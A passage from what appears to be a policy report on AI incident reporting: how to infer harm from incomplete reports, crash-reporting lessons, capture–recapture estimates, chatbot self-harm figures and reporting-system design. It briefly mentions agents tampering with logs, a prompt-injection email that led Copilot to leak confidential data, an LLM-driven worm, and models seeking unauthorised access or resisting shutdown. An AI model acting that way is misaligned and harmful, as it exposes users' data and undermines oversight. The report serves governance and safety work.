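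The value of *s* is the hardest to obtain. An outside team could plant records of invented incidents in the logs and count how many the search finds. Real incidents may be harder to find than planted ones, especially when agents have tampered with the logs. The wiki and RubyGems cases give a rough hint about *s*, because outside researchers uncovered both. After the researchers published their main allegation in the RubyGems case, OpenAI still could not confirm it. Either the allegation was wrong or the company's records were inadequate to test it.

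The dates of the known cases are also hard to interpret. A cluster in May and June could mean that agents became more troublesome that spring, but it could equally mean that developers searched those months most thoroughly or kept better logs for them. METR and Redwood Research could report on only 18 days, so their findings don't cover the weeks before.

### What crash reports add

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report crashes involving automated driving since June 2021, about four years before Article 55 applied. Its Standing General Order on crash reporting covers cars that drive themselves, such as robotaxis, and cars with driver assistance that steers and brakes while a human supervises.

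A company must report a crash if its self-driving or driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash was serious enough. Even fairly minor collisions count for self-driving cars, but the threshold is higher for driver assistance, where reportable crashes include those in which somebody died or an airbag went off. NHTSA originally gave companies a day to report the most serious crashes, and extended this to five days in 2025. It publishes the individual reports with confidential details removed.

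The 30-second rule avoids most of the attribution problem because nobody has to decide whether the software caused the crash before reporting it. A similar rule for AI scribes would cover any serious error in a medical record that the software had helped to write, even if the hospital and the supplier had not agreed on who was to blame.

NHTSA released its first data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems in June 2022. Companies had reported 392 crashes in about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of them (70 per cent), Honda for 90 and all other makers for 29. Newspapers emphasized Tesla's share.

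Tesla's cars automatically send data to the company, so it can learn of a crash, and whether driver assistance was on, without hearing from the driver. Many other makers' cars recorded less or transmitted nothing. Those makers learned of a crash only if an owner, a lawyer or the police contacted them, and the owner might not have known or said that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a maker with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone. It also warns that its counts do not adjust for how many cars a maker has on the road or how far people drive them, and that one crash can produce several reports.

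Dividing by distance would not be enough to fix the comparison. Suppose two makers each have 500 reportable crashes. The first maker's cars send data automatically, so it learns of 450 crashes over 100 million miles. The second relies on complaints and learns of 50 crashes over 50 million miles.

| | First maker | Second maker |
|---|---|---|
| Actual crashes | 500 | 500 |
| Reported crashes | 450 | 50 |
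| Million miles driven | 100 | 50 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 4.5 | 1 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 5 | 10 |

The second maker appears more than four times as safe, but its cars crash twice as often per mile. The regulator would need to know each maker's reporting rate, as well as its mileage, to see this. Robotaxi companies are easier to compare with one another because they own and monitor their fleets, so they learn of nearly every crash.

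AI developers vary at least as much as carmakers in which incidents they can detect. A company that keeps and reviews detailed logs of its agents will find more incidents to report than one that deletes its logs after a week. OpenAI's long list of published cases is therefore poor evidence that its agents behave worse than those of a developer that has published none.

Automatic data collection can also fail. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. An analyst who used NHTSA's data before the late reports arrived would have undercounted Tesla's crashes.

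A company can also file a report on time and leave out the main fact. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA mentioned the collision but not the dragging. The company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in 2024.

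## What a regulator can and cannot infer from reports

A regulator can draw firm conclusions from incomplete reports, but each kind of conclusion has its own requirement. One true report is enough to show that a harm is possible. To show that the harm is growing, the regulator needs a stable reporting rate. To compare two companies, it needs their reporting rates to be equal, and to estimate a total, it needs to know the reporting rate. These conditions follow because the number of reports equals exposure times the harm rate times the reporting rate.

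### What one report proves

One report proves that a harm can happen, provided that the report is true. Several reports also set a minimum for the number of harms:

**harms ≥ reports − false reports − repeat reports**

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot that has never given dangerous medical advice, but one user in 100,000 wrongly reports that its advice made them ill. The company will receive 100 reports of a harm that has never happened. A single report checked against the saved conversation would be better evidence than all 100.

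An empty file proves much less, since a system can harm dozens of people before any of them reports it.

### Trends need a stable reporting rate

Dividing one year's figures by the previous year's gives

**growth in reports = growth in exposure × growth in harm rate × growth in reporting rate**

Each term is a ratio, so 1 means no change. If the reporting rate is stable, the last term is 1 and reports grow as fast as harms. This is true whether the rate is 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

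The condition fails when reporting gets easier. The FTC's new form raised completed complaints by about a third overnight. If fraud had fallen by 10 per cent at the same time, complaints would still have risen by about 20 per cent (0.9 × 1.33).

Press coverage per incident can also change over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as accidents became rarer. A count of news stories could have hidden some of that decline. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes NASA's warning that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot show the total number of incidents or a stable trend.

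A regulator who doubts that the reporting rate is stable can work out how much it would have to change to explain a rise in reports without a rise in harms. If reports have doubled, harms have grown unless victims have become at least twice as likely to report them. A 10 per cent rise in reports could come entirely from victims becoming slightly more likely to report.

Even with a stable reporting rate, the number of reports shows only the trend in total harm, not the trend in the harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues give an example in which total harm rose while the harm rate fell. Companies reported 537 relevant crashes of self-driving cars in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The distance these cars drove also rose, from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

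The 2025 mileage is an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the total for Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. Using 68 per cent alone would give about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million, and using 49 per cent would give about 234 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million. The crash rate falls either way, and would have risen only if the cars had driven less than about 109 million miles.

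### Comparisons need equal reporting rates

For two companies, A and B, the same division gives

**reports per user, A ÷ B = (harm rate, A ÷ B) × (reporting rate, A ÷ B)**

The company with more reports per user does more harm per user if both companies have the same reporting rate, but this ranking can be wrong if their rates differ. In the example of the two carmakers, the one that learned of only 10 per cent of its crashes looked more than four times as safe as the other, although its cars crashed twice as often per mile.

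A regulator can compare two companies' trends in harm even if their reporting rates are far apart, as long as both rates changed by the same proportion. In that case, if A's reports have doubled and B's have stayed level, A's harms have grown faster.

### Totals need a known rate

To estimate a total, the regulator has to divide by the reporting rate:

**harms = reports ÷ reporting rate**

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate the number of victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. IC3 received about 62,000 complaints about these scams in 2025. Anderson found that 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complain to an authority or a Better Business Bureau, which implies multiplying the complaints by about 20, for an estimate of 1.24 million victims.

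That total is hard to believe. The average reported loss was about $117,000, so if the victims who didn't report lost as much, this one type of scam cost Americans about $146 billion in a year. Anderson's surveys covered many frauds with small losses, such as useless weight-loss products, whose victims have little reason to complain. If a quarter of the cryptocurrency victims reported, there were about 248,000 victims in all. Mengesha and colleagues don't rely on the larger figure either, and they decline to classify the trend.

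A regulator who knows the reporting rate only within a range can still calculate bounds:

**reports ÷ highest plausible rate ≤ harms ≤ reports ÷ lowest plausible rate**

If a regulator receives 300 genuine reports with no duplicates, and between 2 and 10 per cent of harms are reported, there were between 3,000 and 15,000 harms. The FTC's sixfold range for fraud losses in 2024 is the same kind of estimate. Other facts can narrow such a range. If only 8,000 people used the system and it could harm each of them only once, the upper limit drops from 15,000 to 8,000.

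Wide bounds are sometimes enough for a decision. A regulator that investigates any system with more than 2,000 victims should investigate this one. If the cut-off were 5,000, the regulator would only need to find out whether the reporting rate is above or below 6 per cent. But the bounds hold only if the assumed range of reporting rates contains the true rate. If only 1 per cent of victims report, there were 30,000 victims, twice the upper bound.

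### Estimating the total from two lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates a total without assuming a reporting rate. Biologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. With reports, a second list of harms serves as the second catch.

Suppose hospital staff have reported 300 errors by an AI scribe and patients have complained about 200, with 60 errors on both lists. Staff therefore reported 30 per cent of the errors that patients complained about. If they reported 30 per cent of all errors too, the total is 300 ÷ 0.3, or 1,000. In general,

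**total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both lists**

The two lists contain 440 different errors, so about 560 are on neither. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, mentions Chapman's correction for small counts, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. The corrected estimate of the total is 991 errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 810 to 1,170.

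That interval accounts only for chance. The method also assumes that both lists cover the same period and contain only real cases, that the matches between them are correct, and that an error on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The last assumption often fails because a glaring error prompts both a staff report and a complaint, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

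This problem is extreme when two databases depend on the same news coverage. Suppose 5,000 AI harms occur and journalists cover 1,000. One database picks up 30 per cent of the covered cases and another picks up 20 per cent, independently of each other. The lists again hold 300 and 200 cases with 60 in common, and the formula again gives 1,000, which is an estimate of the harms in the news and omits the other 4,000. A regulator could not detect the mistake from the three numbers, and Theodoro stresses that no one can use the data to test the assumption behind the method.

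The main AI databases do share their sources. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes the three largest as collections of incidents that the news media reported. Allmendinger and colleagues could match some entries across the three because those entries shared an article link or an AI Incident Database identifier. If editors also copied cases from each other, raising the overlap in the example from 60 to 120, the estimate would fall to 500.

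Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about an old incident can become a separate entry. If a researcher recognised only 40 of the 60 shared cases, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their language model to keep records apart when unsure, which made sense for building a list but would inflate a capture–recapture total.

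Kolomiiets combined 279,485 aviation occurrences from 128 sources but decided against the method because the two global compilations that could have served as independent lists were already among those sources.

A random audit makes a much better second list, because its cases are selected purely by chance. If auditors find 200 errors in a random sample of medical notes and staff had already reported 60 of them, the staff reporting rate is about 30 per cent, regardless of which kinds of error staff tend to notice.

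### Learning from duplicate reports

New York City's parks department relies on residents to report problems with street trees. When a neighbourhood sends few reports, the department cannot tell whether the trees there are healthy or residents seldom report problems. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) used repeat reports, which agencies often treat as a nuisance, to distinguish between these explanations.

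The first report shows that a problem exists. Any further reports before an inspector arrives show how quickly residents report a problem that is definitely there:

**reports per day = later reports ÷ days observed after the first report**

| Damaged tree | Days from first report to inspection | Further reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 4 |

The rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 reports a day, so a problem goes unreported for five days on average. The calculation excludes first reports because every tree in the file has one, and including them would make residents look quicker to report than they are.

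The same rate gives the share of problems that nobody reports. If reports arrive independently at a constant rate of 0.2 a day, the chance that nobody reports a problem lasting ten days is e^(−0.2 × 10), or about 14 per cent. If residents reported 86 such problems, there were about 100 in total.

In New York, Liu and colleagues estimated that residents take 2.2 days on average to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days to report a similar one in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, the delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Areas with more graduates, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents reported faster. The areas that reported fastest had slightly fewer known incidents per tree, so the number of incidents was a poor guide to how readily people reported.

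The twofold gap between the boroughs is probably more reliable than the estimated delays in days. To fit the data, Liu and colleagues' model had to treat about two-thirds of incidents as ones that would get no further reports, and the delay estimates don't account for this.

The method suits problems that many strangers can see. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private ones, such as bedbugs in a flat. It might work for a public chatbot that gives every user the same wrong answer, but not for a false diagnosis in one patient's record, which only a few people will see.

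News articles are also unsuitable for estimating how many incidents were missed, because journalists follow up each other's stories. Mengesha and colleagues' copy of the AI Incident Database held 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents, nearly five per incident. If those reports had been independent and equally likely for every incident, the database would have missed an implausibly small share of AI incidents, less than 1 per cent.

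### Detecting harm to one group

Someone refused a loan cannot tell from one letter whether the lender refuses similar people unusually often. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that such an experience may make sense only alongside other people's, and that many reporting systems do not deliberately try to combine reports.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. If a group makes up 20 per cent of loan applicants and 35 per cent of complainants, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

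The group might simply complain more readily. The test allows for this with a number *b*, the most by which the group's ratio of reports to harms could exceed the average ratio. Then

**group's harm rate ÷ average harm rate ≥ over-representation ÷ *b***

If *b* is 1.25, the group suffers harm at no less than 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average rate. If *b* could be as high as 2, the result is 0.875, and the complaints don't show that the group is harmed more than average. The regulator needs to know only how far the group's reporting rate could differ from everyone else's, not what share of victims report.

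The test runs again after each new report, for many groups at once. Repeated checks would normally produce false alarms, so Dai and colleagues require stronger evidence to keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group at 10 per cent. That guarantee covers only whether a group is over-represented among reports, and whether the group also suffers more harm depends on *b*.

The researchers tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Three versions of the test, set to detect groups over-represented by a factor of more than two, each flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 69 reports. The earliest alarm would have come on 22 February 2021 and the latest on 28 March. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. A regulator in early 2021 would have needed some other clue, such as doctors'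 case studies, to know to check for myocarditis.

A second trial used records of American mortgage applications, so Dai and colleagues knew the true outcomes and could simulate who complained. They looked for groups that lenders refused unusually often despite healthy finances. In one simulation, rejected applicants with the weakest finances complained 90 per cent of the time and those with healthy finances 10 per cent. With the threshold at 1.6, the fastest version of the test raised its first alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the true risk in the groups it flagged was only 1.05 times the average. A more conservative version took 1,688 complaints and flagged groups with 1.71 times the average risk.

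A system can pass the test and still discriminate. Suppose a group suffers harm at twice the average rate, but its victims are only 40 per cent as likely to report as the average victim. The group's share of reports will be only 0.8 times its share of users, so the test will never flag it. This is a serious risk, because Raval found that victims in Black and Hispanic areas complained less often. The regulator also needs to know who uses the system, and often only the company knows that.

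### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for AI harms that no official source counts. It starts with a monitoring question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe (SORT). For self-driving cars, the question is how many crashes causing injury or damage occur per million miles on American public roads in a year. Fixing the question first stops an analyst from changing what counts as harm halfway through.

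The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports filed with the road safety regulator |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Miles driven, from industry and company figures |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a face-recognition error |
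| 4 | Abstain | Experts disagree, or their range is wider than a hundredfold |

Incident databases usually give only a minimum estimate of harm. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate, which is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, so excellent crash data cannot make up for a rough guess at mileage. Whether harm and exposure are each rising or falling determines which of four trajectories applies.

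| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: act urgently |
| Exposure falling | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

These labels describe direction, not size. Total harm can grow even when the label is "mitigating" if use grows faster than the harm rate falls, as happened with self-driving cars.

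To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two on an estimate of 4 million means the true value probably lies between 2 million and 8 million. A computer then draws thousands of values from these ranges and counts how often each trajectory results. If either trend is almost flat or its direction is too uncertain, some or all of the probability goes to "unclassifiable".

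Mengesha and colleagues treat abstaining as a useful result, because it shows which data are missing. They left the trend in wrongful arrests unclassified. The AI Incident Database had six matching entries in both 2022 and 2024, but the number of people covered appears to rise sharply, from six to between 15 and 71. Civil liberties campaigners, however, had documented two cases in each year, and nobody knows how many face-recognition searches state and local police run.

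### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study covers how chatbots respond to Americans who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and compares 2024 with 2025. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, whether or not anyone is injured.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Its estimates of the harms in each entry add up to 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, so harm seems to have risen at least five-thousandfold.

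Of the 12 entries for 2025, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies, and three described broader patterns. Two of those last three account for nearly all of the increase. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other assessed chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harm. Judging by the last digits of the range, the remaining ten entries contributed only about 14 to 25 harms.

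OpenAI's statistic does not belong in that total because it counts users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, many of whom may have received a good reply. It measures exposure, but the language model counted it as harm, so the lower figure of 10,014 is not a reliable minimum.

The statistic also creates a false trend, because the database had an entry based on it for 2025 and none for 2024. If OpenAI had published a similar figure a year earlier, the 2024 total would probably have been in the thousands as well. The statistic also distorts comparisons between companies, because as of May 2026 Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini that could add to its total.

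Mengesha and colleagues found that the language model agreed with human raters on which entries matched the question about as well as the raters agreed with each other. They report no similar test of the harm counts, where the problem arose. Their software is also meant to report no trend when either period has fewer than three full matches. This database had only two in 2024, so the software should not have reported a trend from it, yet they cite the rise as consistent with their main estimate.

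The OECD's monitor was just as hard to interpret. It had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on the number of people using ChatGPT each week, not on the database counts. They scaled that number to all chatbots in the United States, which gave about 34 million users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot and every week of both years, then applied OpenAI's test results for how often its models reply badly.

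| | 2024 | 2025 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | User estimates and OpenAI's 0.15% |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | about 33% | OpenAI's tests of its own models |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | The first row times the second |

Exposure tripled and harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, so the trajectory is "mitigating". The procedure gives that label a probability of 58.6 per cent, with 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating". These probabilities depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which the researchers chose by judgement. They used a factor of two for harm. A factor of five would cut the probability of "mitigating" to about 25 per cent.

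The estimated harm rate is the share of bad replies in the middle row. The user numbers and the 0.15 per cent appear in both harm and exposure, so they largely cancel out. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60 per cent is probably too high for ordinary ones.

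The harm rate still falls under at least one different set of assumptions. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots had not improved at all, about 42 per cent of replies would have been bad, which is below 60 per cent.

The trend in total harm is less certain, because OpenAI did not publish the 0.15 per cent figure until October 2025. If the share had been 0.3 per cent throughout 2024, 4.8 million conversations would have had a bad reply that year, and the total would have fallen in 2025 instead of rising.

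## Design choices for AI incident reporting, tested against the evidence

To estimate harm from reports, a regulator also needs facts such as how many people use an AI system and what share of its victims complain. Nobody will have those facts unless the reporting system's designers arrange to collect them.

### How far the comparison with fraud goes

Findings about fraud victims apply best to harms that ordinary people suffer and notice, such as money lost by following a chatbot's bad advice. People with such problems mostly complain to whoever sold them the service. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. The fraud victims Anderson studied also complained to sellers far more often than to government.

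The comparison with fraud fails for reports by whoever caused the harm, because fraudsters don't report their own frauds, while a law can oblige an AI developer to report its failures. Evidence about companies and banks is a better guide to how developers would behave, though it may lead us to expect too little reporting. Managers who falsify accounts know they have committed a crime, but a developer whose agent misbehaves usually didn't intend it and may find it easier to admit.

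Developers also hold logs, so an auditor with access to them can sample conversations that nobody complained about. A fraud agency has no equivalent way to draw a random sample of scam calls. Sampling is useful because AI harms are often harder to recognise than a missing payment, and people may not report harms they don't recognise.

Rates of any kind are of little use for rare catastrophes. If one happened every 3.3 years on average, about 5 per cent of decades would still have none, so a decade without one proves little. Fully investigating one accident can teach more than counting accidents. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, give the example of American transport, where investigators' findings about root causes have led to life-saving safety rules.

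Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and grouped the design choices into seven dimensions. The last column of the table adds the fraud evidence relevant to each dimension.

| Dimension | Options | Evidence from fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures; holding someone accountable | In theory, firms stay silent if reporting costs them more than the risk of discovery |
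| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, third parties; companies, regulators, other bodies | Victims go to whoever can fix the problem |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | US agencies with no shared definition cannot add up their scam counts |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | People who lost little or nothing seldom report |
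| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Heavy fines can make banks report too much |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Little direct evidence |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit, penalties | Many victims hear nothing back |

Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because a fine for a failure also discourages people from volunteering information about it. They suggest building separate systems for the two goals.

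### Who should report

Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, propose combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, they and their staff could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report anything. Each channel makes up for a weakness in the others. Voluntary reporting can miss incidents, as it did in American hospitals that relied on it, mandatory reporting covers only what the law defines, and the public sees only part of what goes wrong.

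Evidence from aviation gives some support for using several reporting channels. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration, a far higher rate than any fraud survey has found. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other sources contributed. Air traffic staff were the only source for 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. But bird strikes are easy to recognise, and airline staff have no reason to feel ashamed of them.

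Developers may need user reports as well as their own monitoring, because even companies with extensive monitoring seem to rely on people to notice many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Such incidents can include outages, so the share may differ for harm to users.

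The fraud evidence supports requiring companies to pass on the complaints they receive. In the PHLG case, most complaints reached Consumer Sentinel through money-transfer firms. Similarly, by one estimate, manufacturers file 90 per cent of the reports in the US drug and device regulator's central database, because the law requires them to. If AI companies forwarded everything, minor complaints about slow or wordy chatbots would overwhelm the regulator, a danger that Wei and Heim recognise. A company could instead forward complaints of serious harm individually and send only monthly counts of the rest. Because the company would be classifying complaints against itself, the regulator would need to check a sample.

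Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models, running on local computers, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Deployers of such models could report accidental harm, but someone who releases a worm on purpose will not report it, so the regulator has to rely on victims, as a fraud agency does.

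Dixon and Frase also ask designers of public channels to involve the communities that biased AI systems harm most. Raval's finding that victims in Black and Hispanic areas complain less supports their concern. The FTC's easier form did not close that gap, so an AI regulator would probably have to do more than simplify its website.

### Thresholds and near misses

California's reporting threshold mostly depends on whether somebody was hurt, which can be a matter of luck. The AI policy research organisation GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, takes a similar approach. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), it would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events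 such as a model seeking unauthorised access or resisting shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million. The bill would very likely have covered the Hugging Face breach.

Near misses are valuable partly because they are common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. At that ratio, a developer with ten harmful incidents would file about 45 reports of harmless ones. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so the same developer would file up to 3,000. The hospital study probably understates the share of harmless incidents, because staff are more likely to report an error that hurt someone, much as fraud victims are more likely to report a large loss.

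Three thousand reports could still be manageable if most had the same cause. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms as a precedent. Under those rules, related incidents with the same root cause count together towards the threshold. An AI developer could likewise file one report per cause, stating how often the failure occurred and how many people it affected.

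Adding up related cases also reveals harms that are individually small. Ideal's payday loan victims lost $30 to $40 each on average, too little to meet a sensible reporting threshold, but $60 million to $80 million in total. A chatbot that gives the same slightly costly advice to millions of people could do comparable damage.

A duty to report near misses also needs a clear limit. A rule could cover any event that would have met the threshold for harm if one more safeguard had failed, but companies could keep disputing which events qualify. Experience with vague rules is discouraging. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that denied defects existed when safety officials asked for documents. One later recalled cars for the faults it had denied. A list of specific events, such as an agent gaining access to an outside system without permission, would leave less to dispute but would miss new kinds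 of failure.

Exemptions need equal care. Some American states excused companies from reporting data thefts if the data was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Research by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. It also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1 per cent. These results suggest that a reporting duty can make companies more careful. But Kesari measured harm by complaints, so some of the change could reflect how readily people complained.

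A law also has to say which developers it covers. New York's law decides this by the money and computing power used to train a model. Matias and Zhang object that this misses smaller models acting as agents, and would rather judge a system by its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Those criteria reflect the danger better, but spending and computing power are easier to verify. The law could keep its current test for routine duties and require anyone whose agent breaks into an outside system to report it, whatever the size of the model.

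### Short forms and detailed records

The FTC's simpler website brought in about a third more complaints, so designers have good reason to ask for little information. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares existing AI reporting forms on criteria including how many fields they require and whether they allow anonymity. The OECD cut 88 possible criteria for describing an incident to 29, of which seven are mandatory, according to its paper *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. The mandatory criteria include the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to it.

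That last item could be hard for a victim to supply. New York's form has a similar problem. Members of the public will be able to use it, but it must ask why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Few people know the statutory definition. A better public form would ask what happened and let the office decide whether the event qualifies, as FBI analysts do with complaints about scams.

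A short account rarely explains why an AI system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Public notices described the flaw but not how Copilot processed the instructions, so outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

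Ezell and colleagues deal with this by separating what a report should contain from what a developer should keep for investigators.

| Information | In the report | Kept in case investigators ask |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Relevant log entries, with private details removed | Complete inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning |
| The AI system | Exact model and version, public documentation, basic settings | Training details and a record of changes |
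| The agent's tools | What each tool was and what it allowed | What the agent did with it, how it got access, any errors |

Users don't need to supply the technical details of an incident. OpenAI's feedback form lets people include a conversation's identifier, which the company can use to find the logs. A user could therefore file a report in a minute, and the developer could add the details later. Wei and Heim suggest a similar arrangement for serious incidents, in which a company sends a brief notice soon after discovering the incident and completes the report after investigating.

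Replies to people who report incidents have received less attention than reporting forms. The FTC's redesign changed too much at once to show how much people's expectations matter, but some American railway companies left a confidential scheme for reporting close calls because they thought it was ineffective, which hints that expectations do matter. A regulator can't investigate every report, but it could cheaply send each person a reference number and later tell them whether others had reported the same problem.

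### Candour and liability

McGregor warns that companies' own records of harm could be used against them in court, and notes that a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction in March 2026, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies may keep fewer records to limit this legal risk, which would make even mandatory reports less useful.

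The usual proposal is a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for companies that report. GovAI wants governments to pilot one, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from their participation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. The White House's AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

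Most advocates of AI incident reporting take aviation as their model. Pilots and other staff report to NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish them. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also ran a scheme with much the same design for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already withhold much technical information.

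Survey evidence is more encouraging. Seventy-two per cent of doctors surveyed said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But people often overstate what they would do, and a doctor's fear of a lawsuit may differ from a company's. Kaplow and Shavell's model implies that protecting reports will do little to encourage reporting when an incident is unlikely to be discovered otherwise and reporting it would drive customers away.

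A broad safe harbour could also harm victims. If someone loses money or their health because of an AI system, shielding the developer from liability takes away their compensation. A narrower version would stop courts from using the report itself as evidence but leave the underlying logs available to them. The case for full protection is stronger for near misses, since there is usually nobody to compensate. The protection could also depend on reporting promptly and completely.

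Legal protection is compatible with a duty to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules, which require reports of certain events, remove identifying details and avoid punishing the reporter. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) argues that employees who report credible dangers should be guaranteed protection from retaliation. The evidence on corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source of information.

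For voluntary schemes, IAPS suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. Suppose a developer deposits $50 million. If it hides an incident that has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, its expected loss is $5 million, 50 times the expected fine under California's law. The deposit also guarantees that the penalty can be collected. But if the chance of discovery is only 0.1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $50,000, so the deposit works only alongside audits or whistleblowers that make discovery more likely.

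### Who receives, investigates and publishes

Robusto proposes a voluntary reporting centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards. NIST cannot punish companies, which should make them more willing to report, but it also could do little about companies that refused. Wei and Heim add that regulators can be reluctant to collect reports that make their own supervision look bad, which is a reason to send reports to an outside body.

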